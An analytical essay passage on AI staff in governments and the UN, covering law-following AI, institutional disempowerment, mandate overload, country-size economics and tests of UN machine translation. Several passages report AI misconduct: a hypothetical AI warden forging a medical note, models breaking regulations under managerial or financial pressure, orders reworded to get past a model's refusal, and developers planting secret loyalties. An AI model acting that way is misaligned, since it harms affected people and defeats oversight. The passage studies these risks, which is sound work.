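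Requiring more officials to cooperate makes it more likely that someone will refuse an unlawful order, but also that someone will block a lawful one. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of twenty officials, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order and a 2 per cent chance of blocking a lawful one. The chance that at least one refuses an unlawful order is 88 per cent, and the chance that at least one blocks a lawful order is 33 per cent. With five officials, those chances fall to 41 per cent and 10 per cent.

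Smaller staffs may still behave better for other reasons. Start-ups often get worse as they grow, and few people think hiring more managers makes a chief executive more honest. But the start-ups that survive long enough to grow tend to have had unusually good founders, so some decline is likely whatever their size. Governments have not gone through the same selection and may depend more on the checks they inherited.

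The calculation also assumes that officials decide independently, which colleagues often don't. The UN staff who understood the killing in Rwanda as a civil war made that mistake together, and hiring more people who thought the same way would not have corrected it. Having more officials helps only if they differ in outlook and are willing to act on their own views.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

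In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose building AI agents that refuse to break the law. An AI agent is a system that can carry out tasks on a computer as a human expert would, and they argue that it should be loyal to the person it works for only within the law. They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when getting caught would harm that person more than the offence would benefit them.

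O'Keefe and his co-authors illustrate the danger with a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. In the United States the prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden does the same thing, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only "persons", the medical staff were deceived, and in this example the state is immune. Since punishment afterwards would fail, O'Keefe and his co-authors want the law to bar AI agents from certain government posts unless they demonstrably follow the law.

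They are sceptical of banning government AI altogether, though they do not rule it out. Governments would forgo better public services under a ban, and may need trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. They also expect competition with foreign governments to make a ban hard to keep.

A reliable machine could be a better check on a leader than a human staff. If one model did the work of all twenty officials in the example and refused 95 per cent of unlawful orders, it would do better than their 88 per cent. But the leader could reword the order and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, at least one of fourteen attempts will probably succeed. A human official would remember having refused, and might tell a journalist before the leader tried again. A machine would need a similar safeguard, such as a log of refusals that goes automatically to people outside the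 leader's control. It might also fail to recognise an unlawful order because leaders could give it false information about recent events, as Davidson and his co-authors point out.

Current models are far from uniformly reliable. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether twelve language models, acting as purchasing assistants for a company, would comply with a regulation. Under identical conditions, compliance rates differed by as much as 46 percentage points between models. Demands from managers, financial incentives, pressure from employees and information about how peers had fared each caused large failures. Some models treated the regulation as binding however it was worded, but others were more likely to break it when the penalty was low. Benchmark scores did not predict which models would comply, and putting the rule in a model's instructions was not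 enough to ensure compliance.

Human purchasing officers also bend rules for their managers, so these failures do not prove that people would do better. But they show that an organisation has to test the particular model it plans to use. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests agents by giving them harmless-looking requests that could lead them to break EU law, then checking their actions against a list of legal requirements. A secretariat could write a similar test for its own financial rules.

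Even a machine that followed the law perfectly would not replace every useful act of disobedience, because some of those acts break rules. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a UN human rights official in Geneva, gave the French authorities a confidential report in which children in the Central African Republic described sexual abuse by French soldiers. The UN suspended him and later cleared him. A machine that strictly followed confidentiality rules would probably not have sent the report. *Blind Refusal* (2026) finds that language models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate.

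A machine that broke rules whenever it judged them unjust would be dangerous in other ways. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for machines to follow law rather than morality: laws are clearer, have more democratic legitimacy and come with procedures for settling disputes. But the workshop's participants asked how strictly a machine should obey the law, and whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. Bullock and his co-authors give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police usually tolerate this from people, but the software's behaviour led to a recall in 2022.

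The case for law is weaker in an international body. Member states disagree about what the UN Charter allows, and often no court settles the question. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, describes the proposal's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Someone would still have to enforce those duties, and the UN's immunity generally prevents national courts from hearing claims against it. A person harmed by a UN official is therefore already in much the same position as the prisoner with the AI warden. Replacing a UN official with an AI would remove less legal protection than replacing an American prison warden, but preventing harm is even more important at the UN.

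### When institutions no longer need people

The argument about refusal concerns individual orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument about why institutions serve people at all, which does not require a tyrant or a disobedient machine:

1. States serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, but also because states need their taxes, labour and military service.
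2. This need has given rulers reasons to educate people, extend their rights and avoid antagonising the soldiers and officials on whom they rely.
3. As AI does more of the work, states need people less. Competition with other states, lower costs and the wish for tighter control all encourage governments to adopt it anyway.
4. Elections and parliaments continue, but citizens and officials have less to withhold. Politicians increasingly ask machines which laws to pass and even what the law is.
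5. Governments then have less reason to do what people want, and people have less power to change course.

Their main evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and tends to be less responsive to its citizens because it hardly needs to tax them. This supports the idea that need matters, but does not show that it is indispensable. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades.

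*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Progress so far has been fast enough to make that assumption reasonable. It is harder to predict whether governments would use capable machines to do without people or to serve them better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

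Kulveit and colleagues write about economies, cultures and states, but the same steps could occur in an international body. Its members need a common staff partly because governments distrust one another's figures. They also need one another's experts, as when a country downstream relies on hydrologists upstream. If a rich member could forecast foreign floods and harvests with its own AI and satellites, it would have less reason to pay for the common staff or to listen to a country whose experts it used to need. That country would keep its vote but lose some of its bargaining power.

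The secretariat's incentives could change too. The United States and China are together responsible for about two-fifths of the UN's regular budget. A secretariat that needed their money but hardly anyone's labour would be somewhat like a state that lives on oil revenue and depends little on its citizens' work.

But governments need one another for much more than expertise. Even with better forecasts, they would still rely on one another to prevent radio interference, open borders to relief convoys and supply troops for peace missions. Cheap expertise would also help small countries depend less on powerful members and their experts, because a three-person diplomatic mission could check technical claims it now has to take on trust.

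The mechanism is most likely to matter in bodies that mainly produce shared knowledge. Hundreds of scientists from many countries write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The work is slow, but afterwards many countries have scientists who know how the panel reached its conclusions and can defend them to their own ministers. A machine could write a more accurate report, but countries might then have no scientists who could defend it in this way.

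### Moral judgement and AI as infrastructure

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) ask what officials contribute as people who are responsible for their actions. They think a bureaucracy has two purposes. One is to carry out the legislature's will faithfully, which makes the bureaucracy legitimate. The other, which they call stewardship, is to keep the state stable and capable over the long term, including when a new government swings to an extreme.

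Weber's ideal officials serve only the first purpose well, because they carry out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Stewardship requires discretion, partly because no set of instructions covers every case and somebody has to interpret them. A capable machine could do much of that interpretation. The other reason comes from the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. A more capable machine would not supply this variety, and using the same system everywhere could destroy it.

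Responsibility also depends on being able to suffer a penalty. Officials care about their liberty, rank and income, which helps keep them within the rules. A machine may respond to incentives, but its operators can change those responses or delete its memory. Treating the machine as the responsible party creates what Schmitz and Bryson call an "ethics sink", in which responsibility disappears.

Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically sent debt notices to welfare recipients, who then had to prove the notices wrong. Niu argues that automation let the government continue the policy long after complaints would have overwhelmed a manual bureaucracy. This is plausible, since staff handling every case would have faced the errors one by one. But human officials did not stop the scheme either, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that its method might be unlawful. Keeping human officials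 helps little if those who hear the complaints cannot influence those who run the policy.

Schmitz and Bryson do not conclude that governments should avoid AI. They compare it to the files, procedures and hierarchies that already extend what officials can do without bearing any responsibility themselves. AI could be the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of a bureaucracy as long as people set its direction. They propose three conditions:

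- Clear and just lines of accountability lead to human beings, who must have real discretion and not merely take the blame.
- People can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- The system does not damage either legitimacy or stewardship.

Supporters of keeping human officials think officials can check a model's output even when nobody understands how the model works. For example, if a machine highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check those points against the documents. This works well for a pair of short texts, but checking a summary of thousands of documents in the same way would use up the time the machine saved.

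The third condition involves a trade-off, because a system that carries out instructions faster may also remove useful resistance. Schmitz and Bryson expect that organisations can usually avoid this trade-off, since most perform well below their potential on both purposes. But they also warn that an efficient, obedient bureaucracy can serve a bad government, and suggest testing whether a hostile new leadership could quickly use the system for its own ends. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) similarly argues that reforms meant to make administration more accountable can also make it easier for a later government to manipulate. A secretariat should likewise judge a system by how the secretariat's next head could use it.

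### Bodies without police

A Secretary-General with a staff of obedient machines could not stage a coup in the usual sense, because the UN has no police force and borrows its peacekeepers from governments. The national officials who carry out its resolutions can also still object. This protection would weaken only if governments automated their own staffs too.

A more realistic danger is that a secretariat's machines would serve one member state at the expense of the others. UN staff come from nearly every country, so no government can count on the loyalty of all of them. A secretariat that ran on a single company's model would depend on that company and on the government that regulates it. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider could withdraw its product or use it for blackmail. Davidson and his co-authors add that developers could give a system a secret loyalty, which every copy would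 share. They recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers. The UN's providers would also have to come from more than one country, or a single government might be able to pressure all of them.

Some international officials have direct power over individuals. In many countries the UN refugee agency decides who counts as a refugee, because the government does not. An applicant cannot vote the agency out and generally cannot sue it, so a fair result depends heavily on the interviewer and on whoever reviews the decision. An interviewer may notice that a frightened applicant is leaving something out, or may refuse to apply a rule that would send a family back into danger. The case for keeping human officials is much stronger for this work than for compiling the agency's statistics.

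## Whether lack of information is what limits global governance

Much of the hope for machine staff rests on the assumption that a lack of usable information holds governments back. Better staff work would let delegates settle more if they fail to act because they cannot find, read or compare what the staff produce. It would help much less if they have the facts and still disagree, or will not pay. The UN's own records contain evidence for both explanations.

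### 860 hours of reading

In August 2025 the Secretary-General reported to member states on how they create, use and retire mandates. According to that report, the United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and the committees below them have issued mandates through more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946. Recent budget documents still cite nearly 4,000 such texts to justify spending. More than 240 committees and other bodies needed the Secretariat's support in 2025. The UN held 27,000 meetings in 2024, more than a hundred for every working day, and the Secretariat published over 1,100 reports.

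Reports to the three main organs average around 11,300 words, about a third more than the recommended limit. The table shows how long one person would need to read a year's reports at 240 words a minute, with no breaks.

| Length of each report | Total words | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|
| Present average (11,300 words) | 12.4 million | 860 |
| Recommended limit (about 8,500 words) | 9.4 million | 650 |
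| Two-page summary (1,000 words) | 1.1 million | 76 |

These totals are rough because the average covers only reports to the main organs, and other reports may be shorter or longer. Many delegates also read in a second or third language, which is slower.

In a mission with three diplomats, each would need to read for about 290 hours, or seven working weeks, before anyone went to a meeting. No mission attempts this. A small one usually picks a few subjects that matter at home and follows its regional group or a larger friendly state on the rest. Small states do lack reading time, and good machine summaries could help them form their own views on more subjects.

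Finding the right document is also difficult. More than twenty UN bodies issue mandates, but only a few registries collect them. A delegate who wants to know whether anyone is already doing a task may have to ask several offices, which the United Nations says is a particular burden on smaller delegations. Since 1990, an average of twenty subjects a year have appeared both in General Assembly resolutions and in those of the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. About fifty citations in the budget documents refer to mandates that appear inactive, such as the Millennium Development Goals, whose deadline was 2015.

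Software is well suited to this kind of problem. The UN has built a digital registry of mandates, and the Secretary-General proposes AI tools that would summarise information for members and flag possible duplication in draft texts.

Download counts do not establish that the reports go unread. Nearly 65 per cent of the 2024 reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads each, and the UN concludes that most are not widely read. But 2,000 downloads would be about ten for every delegation, and the figures do not show who the readers were. The UN also cautions that downloads do not prove or disprove a report's usefulness.

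Members also create some of the load themselves. About 55 per cent of active mandates call for reports, and more than 60 per cent of reports cover recurring topics. Governments often ask for a report when they cannot agree to do anything else. Keeping to the existing word limit would cut the reading by a quarter without any new technology, yet reports have grown 40 per cent longer since 2005. Given Simon's point about attention, easier drafting risks lengthening them further.

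### The 2006 review

Members have tried before to clear out old mandates. At a 2005 summit, they called for a review of every mandate more than five years old. In a report the following year, the Secretary-General identified four problems: burdensome reporting, overlap between UN bodies, an unwieldy structure for carrying out the work, and too little money for the tasks. The talks ended in 2008 without the intended results, and the UN now says the same problems have intensified.

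The Secretary-General says the process became unmanageable because members took up the mandates one by one. This explanation supports the idea that a lack of information was the limit. A language model could sort 4,000 texts by subject, age and responsible office in an afternoon, and the 2025 study already relies on data analysis that was not available in 2006.

Eugene Chen puts more of the blame on bargaining in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* (casquebleu, 2025). (UN80 is the UN's reform programme for its eightieth anniversary.) Every mandate had champions among member states and among staff who used it to justify their posts. No group wanted to come out worse than its rivals. Mandates were also not clearly linked to money, so cutting one did not free funds for something better. Chen notes that the review did make members more aware of their mandates. If so, they gained information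 and still could not agree on what to cut.

This can happen among governments that know everything relevant. Suppose the members form ten groups, each with one favourite mandate. Each mandate is worth 3 to its own group and nothing to the others, and it costs every group 1. If the members consider abolishing one mandate at a time, its group objects because it would lose 3 and save only 1. Where decisions need general agreement, all ten mandates remain. Yet if the members abolished all ten at once, every group would save 10 and lose 3.

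A machine could help find the package, since matching up 4,000 mandates is much harder than matching up ten. But Chen's point about money still applies with software, because the package is attractive only if abolishing a mandate saves money that the members get back or can use elsewhere. If the savings go into the general budget, each group loses 3 and gains nothing, so no package will persuade it.

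Chen also disputes the premise of the exercise. Members routinely replace most old mandates, and most existing ones date from the past ten years. He thinks duplication arises mainly because Secretariat offices coordinate badly, and that the Secretary-General, who has broad discretion to assign work, could deal with it directly. He suspects that a review of mandates lets the Secretary-General pass that unpleasant job to the members.

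The UN's figures partly support him. About half of the mandates in the development budget are cited by more than one office, and the UN admits that coordination is limited when offices prepare their budgets. But other figures count against him. Nearly half of all active mandates instruct a particular office to act, so the Secretary-General is not always free to reassign the work. A program that found two offices doing the same job would be useful only if somebody were then willing to tell one of them to stop. The General Assembly returned to the subject in a 2026 resolution on mandates, so members will have another chance to show whether better lists of mandates lead to different choices.

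### Money and vetoes

In 2024 more than 15 per cent of General Assembly resolutions ordered new activities "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. Such resolutions are over four times as common as in 2000. The members who adopt them know they are not providing funds, because the phrase is in the text. More detailed estimates than the Assembly already gets might embarrass members a little, but would not provide the money.

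Machines could make some of this work cheaper. The Secretariat spent more than $360 million in 2024 on the direct costs of meetings and reports, such as editing and translation, which was over a tenth of its regular budget. But members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion in unpaid dues, most of it from the United States. Even eliminating those direct costs entirely would have covered less than a quarter of the debt. The UN Charter obliges members to pay, and the governments in arrears already know how much they owe.

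Vetoes show even more clearly that lack of information is not always what limits global governance. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, eleven of the Security Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution deploring the invasion. Russia vetoed it, and a fuller briefing would not have changed its vote.

The Assembly's routine business is harder to interpret. More than 30 per cent of the subjects of its 1990 resolutions were still on its agenda for resolutions in 2024. Since 2010, more than half of the resolutions on recurring subjects have been extremely or very similar to earlier versions, and more than 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions for review or termination. These patterns could reflect inattention, which a machine could correct with reminders, or a settled compromise that nobody wants to reopen. The United Nations points out that repeated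 discussion sometimes builds agreement slowly and that small changes of wording can have large practical effects.

### The plastics treaty

The talks on a plastic pollution treaty are a good test because they involved a great deal of science and text. Governments agreed in March 2022 to negotiate a binding treaty by the end of 2024. They missed the deadline at a session in Busan, South Korea, and a further session in Geneva ended on 15 August 2025 without an agreed text.

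The main dispute was over whether the treaty should limit how much new plastic the world makes. About a hundred governments wanted a limit. Plastic is made from oil and gas, so a limit would threaten the exports of Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers, which wanted the treaty to deal with waste. The United States also opposed limits on production. The chair offered a draft without them, which many of the other governments rejected as too weak. The negotiators had also never settled whether they could vote if consensus failed, so in practice a few governments could block a text.

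In Geneva the draft grew from 22 pages to 35, and the number of bracketed passages, which mark disputed wording, rose to nearly 1,500. A machine could have kept track of the brackets, grouped those that arose from the same disagreement and shown a small delegation which ones affected it. This would have saved tired negotiators a lot of time.

Better information probably would not have produced a treaty. New information changes a government's decision only if it shifts the expected result enough to favor a different choice. Suppose a country thinks a production limit would cost it between zero and $4 billion a year, with an average of $2 billion, and values the cleaner seas at $1 billion a year. It will refuse the limit. If a study convinces it that the real cost is $0.5 billion, it should accept, but if the study finds a cost of $3 billion, it will refuse with more confidence. A large petrochemical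 exporter also probably knows its own costs better than any secretariat does.

Governments have acted on new information before. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987. The discovery made the danger hard to deny, but manufacturers were also developing substitutes, so giving up the old chemicals was becoming cheaper. The equivalent for plastics would be a good, cheap substitute, or a payment to producers large enough to make up for lost sales. Machines might help to invent the substitute or calculate the payment, but someone would still have to provide the money.

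### The size of nations

The plastics talks failed mainly because governments wanted different things from a common rule. Economists have studied the same difficulty when asking why the world has many countries instead of one. Their work is also relevant to another assumption behind the hope for machine staff, that cheaper administration favours larger political units.

Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore set out the standard model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). People live evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and countries of equal size divide the line between them. Each country has one government, which is in the middle and costs *k* however many people it serves. A person right next to the government gets a benefit *g* from it. Each unit of distance reduces that benefit by *ga*, where *a* is the fraction of *g* lost per unit.

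In *International Conflict, Defense Spending and the Size of Countries*, Alesina and Spolaore (1996) use distance to represent differences in preferences as well as geography. Someone far from the government lives under laws that suit other people better. The fixed cost of government includes a monetary system, a bureaucracy and tax collection.

In a country of size *s*, people live *s*/4 from the government on average, and each pays *k*/*s* in tax. The average cost per person is therefore:

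*ga* × *s*/4 + *k*/*s*

The first part rises with size and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the best size:

*s* = 2 × √(*k* / *ga*)

| Cost of distance (*ga*) | Cost of a government (*k*) | Best size | Number of countries | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2 or 3 | about 0.05 |
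| 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.025 |

If a government costs a quarter as much, the best size halves, because small groups can now afford their own. Cutting the burden of distance to a quarter doubles the best size, because people mind sharing less. Either change makes people better off, but the two together leave the borders where they were.

Machine staff would mostly lower *k*. Drafting, record-keeping, translation and tax administration are typical fixed costs, and a country of 10,000 people needs many of the same laws and forms as a country of ten million. A small island that could get competent legal drafting and flood forecasts from software would have less need to share those services with its neighbours. Globally, there is much less to save. The UN's regular budget is about $3.6 billion a year, or 45 cents per person worldwide, which is too little to keep many governments out of common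 arrangements.

The effect on *ga* is less certain. Translation helps people who speak different languages understand each other, and software could adapt a common rule to local conditions more cheaply than officials can. Small groups in the Habermas Machine experiment ended up less divided, which suggests that machines might reduce disagreement a little. But translating a rule does little to win over a country that dislikes it, and the oil producers in Geneva understood what the other side wanted and still disagreed.

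### When cheap government breaks up a union

Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, gives a simpler example with three equally populated regions in a row, North, Centre and South, which can either unite or govern themselves. Suppose a separate government costs each person 9 and a shared one costs each person 3, so union saves everyone 6. The shared government follows the Centre's preferences, which are in the middle, and people in the North and South each lose 7 by living under it.

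The North and South would each be worse off by 1 in the union, so two-thirds of the voters choose to separate, and the Centre loses its saving of 6. Counting one person from each region, the union would have saved 18 in taxes and caused losses of 14 from unwelcome policies. The majority therefore breaks up a union that was worth having, even though the voters know all the figures.

If machines halve the fixed cost, a separate government costs 4.5 a person and a shared one 1.5. Union then saves only 9 in total but still causes losses of 14, so separation, which voters already preferred, becomes the right choice. If machines instead reduce the loss in the North and South from 7 to 5, each of those regions gains 1 from union and everybody votes for it.

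The Centre could also save the original union by paying the other two regions. Charging each person in the Centre 14/3 and paying each person in the North and South 7/3 would leave everyone better off by 4/3. A machine could work this out immediately. But Spolaore notes that the North and South may not believe the Centre will keep paying after they have joined. International bodies have the same problem with promises of aid in return for signing a treaty.

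Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, argues that societies can reduce the political problems caused by their differences through institutions that protect minorities and credibly compensate them. A machine might make such promises easier to keep by monitoring payments, or by releasing money automatically as the Nepal flood framework did. This seems a more promising way to extend shared government than cheaper paperwork, but it requires the paying governments to give up control of the money in advance.

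The claim that voters choose too many countries depends on the model's assumptions. With the original figures of 1 and 0.01, majority voting produces about seven countries along the line, when five would be best. David Friedman, reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, objects that different assumptions can reverse this result. If the harm from distance rises steeply near the border, a few people there may lose a great deal but lack the votes to leave, and countries will be too big. This is one reason small states value a consensus rule even when it lets others block things they want.

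Outside threats also affect the size of countries. In their 1996 paper, Alesina and Spolaore add a chance of conflict between people from different countries, which makes size useful for defence. If the chance of conflict multiplied by the amount at stake is 0.5, the number of countries under majority voting falls from seven to five. Fear of a common enemy can therefore enlarge political units even when administration is no cheaper, but the world as a whole has no outside enemy.

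### Where the model fits international bodies badly

A country supplies nearly all its public services within one set of borders, but international bodies can be any size. A government can belong to both a river commission with four members and a postal union with nearly two hundred. Cheaper secretariats would make more international bodies worth having. The model suggests that many of the new bodies would be small, formed by governments that want similar things.

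Small bodies are no use for problems that extend beyond their members' borders. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, list as one benefit of size the ability to deal with effects that cross regional borders. European countries would overfish if each set its own fishing policy, and a policy on global warming might justify decisions at the world level. A machine secretariat does not stop fish or carbon dioxide from crossing borders, so governments cannot escape disagreement on these subjects by forming smaller groups.

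Alesina and colleagues also mention administrative and congestion costs, which rise as a unit gets bigger. They set these costs aside because such costs matter only for very large countries, and half of all countries had fewer than about six million people. But an organisation with 193 members that serves eight billion people is very large, and its 860 hours of reading are a congestion cost. This is the strongest reason to think machine staff could help large bodies in particular.

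The model can be extended to include congestion. If congestion adds 0.25 × *s* to each person's cost, with *ga* at 1 and *k* at 0.01, the best size is about 0.14. If machines remove only the congestion, the best size rises to 0.2. If they also cut the fixed cost to a quarter of its value, the best size falls to 0.1, below the original 0.14. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that the same technology can make a large body work better while giving its members less reason to want one.

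More small countries would in turn need more common rules. Small countries depend heavily on foreign trade, so they have a strong interest in keeping it open, which requires agreements with many other countries. The UN's 51 founding members formed 1,275 pairs of governments that might disagree. Its 193 members now form 18,528 pairs. Machines could brief each government on what the others want, but each government would still have to decide how much of it to accept.

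## How well machines do the work of an international secretariat

UN bodies already use machines for much of their staff work, but they have published few measurements of how well the machines do it. In November 2026 Kirill Logvinov, a Russian foreign ministry official, said the Secretariat uses machines for translation, short meeting summaries, drafting and editing, preliminary document analysis, and search (Верпета, 2026, *Секретариат ООН уже использует нейросети в своей работе, рассказали в МИД РФ*). UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department, reports that the number of UN projects involving AI rose from 406 in 2023 to 729 in 2024. Most of those projects serve development goals such as decent work, so the total is a poor guide to how much AI is used in secretariat work.

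Outside inspectors have only begun to examine how well machines do secretariat work. The Joint Inspection Unit (2026), which oversees organisations across the UN system, issued six reports in 2025, none about AI. Its 2026 programme includes reviews of digital transformation, data governance and shared services. The shared services review, which includes translation, is meant to check whether the promised savings have appeared. Most of the figures below come from the organisations that use the tools.

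### Meetings, drafts, statistics and outbreaks

Speech recognition software transcribes UN meetings and press briefings. According to a notice on the United Nations' *Noon Briefing by Stéphane Dujarric, Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2026), the transcripts are not official records. Apparently nobody corrects them before they go online. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Fifth Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2026), the chair opens the "resumed ATS session", presumably the eightieth, and in the United Nations (2026) transcript of a briefing in May, the UN80 reform programme appears as the "UNAD Initiative".

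Anyone who follows the UN will recognize those slips, but a wrong figure or a missing "not" is much harder to notice. Staff still prepare the official records, but the UN reported in 2025 that delays had built up in both the word-for-word and summary versions. A delegate may therefore have only the machine's text for some time.

The evidence that the emergency fund's drafting tool saves hours is OCHA's own estimate. A proper test would also compare the errors in notes written with and without the tool. The evidence on document analysis is also incomplete. Data analysis for the 2025 mandate review found many resolutions with nearly the same wording, but a count of similar texts does not show how often two resolutions actually duplicate each other. Someone who knows the subject would have to check a sample.

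The UN launched its System Data Commons, a platform for statistics, on 17 September 2026. UNECA's *New UN system platform puts millions of data points at users' fingertips* (2026) describes a website where people can search nearly 44 million data points from 26 UN entities in everyday language and trace each figure to its source. These totals don't measure the accuracy of the answers, which users have to check. Even a correct figure may not be the one the user needs. In 2022 about 2.2 billion people lacked what the UN calls "safely managed" drinking water, while about 700 million lacked even a "basic" service. Someone who asks how many people have no clean water could get either number, and will learn of the other only by looking up the definition.

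In outbreak detection, machines do the first step and people do the rest. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, which collects news reports and other public material, removes duplicates and sorts the rest by topic. Analysts pick out the signals that look serious, and WHO then asks the government concerned to verify them. Under the International Health Regulations, the government must reply or at least acknowledge the request within 24 hours.

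On 31 December 2019 the system picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January. Confirmation therefore took longer than detection, and faster software would not have shortened the wait. One success also cannot show how many outbreaks the system misses or how much time analysts spend on false alarms.

### WHO's interpreting test

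Interpreting, or translating speech as people talk, has been tested much more thoroughly. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) describes how the organisation's interpreters took 18 speeches from the 2024 World Health Assembly, three in each of its six official languages. Wordly, a commercial product, interpreted each speech into the other five languages, producing 90 interpretations. Graders scored every segment of one or two sentences as good (1), poor (0.5) or unacceptable (0), with a pass mark of 75 per cent. They also failed any interpretation that contained a "reputational risk", meaning an error that could expose a speaker to ridicule, cause a diplomatic incident or disrupt the meeting.

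The 90 interpretations scored 46 per cent on average, ranging from 5 to 83. Only one, from English into French, reached the pass mark. Strictly speaking, even that one did not pass, because each of the 90 contained at least one reputational risk.

Some errors were merely silly, such as "Chris" for Greece and "Heidy" for Haiti, but others changed the meaning while sounding normal. When one speaker said in Arabic that maternal mortality had fallen by about 70 per cent, the software rendered this in French and Russian as a fall *to* about 70 per cent, which would leave more than twice as many deaths. When Spain's delegate referred to terrorist attacks by Hamas, the software's Arabic transcription named the United States instead. A human interpreter who misses a name can leave it out or say "the President", but the software inserted a guess. It also lagged by up to 32 seconds, compared with about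 five for a human interpreter, and sometimes never reached the last sentences of a speech.

The test has weaknesses. Most of the graders were WHO language staff, whose own work was at stake. Nearly all the graders knew that a machine had produced the output and could compare it with the original. They did not grade human interpreters on the same speeches. They also chose the speeches for their difficulty, and half were very fast.

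The product turned speech into text, translated the text and read it aloud, and errors accumulated over these three stages. If each stage handled 90 per cent of segments correctly and the failures were independent, 73 per cent would come out right, just below the pass mark. The software is more than a year old, and newer systems probably do better. WHO presented the study as a baseline for later tests. Still, an error like the one about Hamas would be serious whatever the average score.

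WHO concluded that staff could use AI interpreting among themselves, preferably with someone present who understood the languages, but not in meetings with outsiders. Its *Internal facing* and *External facing* guidance similarly forbids staff to use AI translation for governing-body documents, official communications or publications unless WHO's translators review and approve the result. For text such as internal emails, a disclaimer is enough.

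These rules assume that a human alternative exists. WHO's technical units had asked about AI interpreting because they were short of money for meetings. Slator's *United Nations Lacks Funds to Ensure Language Accessibility* reports that the UN's cash crisis has ended some sign-language interpreting and live captioning and has limited spoken interpretation and document translation. A rough machine version may help a delegate who would otherwise understand nothing to follow the subject, but it would be reckless to vote based on it.

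### Written translation

Official documents usually go first to a translator, who now often starts from a machine draft, and then a more senior colleague called a reviser may check the translation. The supplementary tables to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the pattern of conferences* (2025) give the number of words translated per staff member per working day.

| Office | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2020–2024 |
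|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 2,182 | 2,125 | 2,253 | +3% |
| Geneva | 1,914 | 2,166 | 2,527 | +32% |
| Vienna | 2,211 | 2,108 | 2,702 | +22% |
| Nairobi | 1,814 | 2,215 | 2,339 | +29% |

None of this increase is attributed to AI in the tables. The 2024 figures leave out the service that translates into English, and 2020 was unusual because of the pandemic. Measured from 2021, the rise in Nairobi is only about 6 per cent. It is hard to tell from these figures how much faster translators work with a machine.

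The figures for revision changed far more. Across the four offices, the amount of in-house translation that revisers checked fell by 59 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while the total amount of translation fell by 9 per cent. AI is probably not the main reason, because more than half of the drop in New York, where it was largest, came in 2020, before today's language models existed. Staff shortages and a greater willingness to let experienced translators finish their own work without revision may have contributed. Machine drafts were therefore introduced into a service where second readers were already becoming scarce.

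Readers seem satisfied with the UN's translated documents. In its 2024 survey, 403 of 451 ratings were "good" or "very good", and only seven were "poor" or "very poor". Most delegates, however, read a document in one language. They can tell whether it reads well but will rarely notice that it differs from the Russian or Spanish version. The results are also published by office rather than by language, so they do not show whether some languages get worse service.

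### The dispute over language staff

On 24 November 2026 journalists asked the Secretary-General's spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, whether AI was replacing UN staff. Deen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence at the UN*, quotes him as saying that the aim is to make people more efficient, not to eliminate jobs, and that the UN uses AI in analysis and translation "but always, always with a human in the loop". He added that the UN was still working out how best to use the technology. Naïma Abdellaoui, a reviser at the UN in Geneva and a staff representative, reports in *Artificial Intelligence at UN* (2026) that when reporters pressed him, he acknowledged a staff cut of about 20 per cent the previous year and said that technology "has led to elimination of posts".

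Dujarric's "always" is too strong for the UN system as a whole. The raw transcripts are one exception. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) uses AI to translate web pages into Spanish and French, and warns in *Use of artificial intelligence on this website* that it cannot guarantee complete accuracy. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) offers an unofficial machine translation of its *Report on the challenges and opportunities of the use of AI-powered interpretation* (2025) on request. Dujarric may have been thinking only of official documents.

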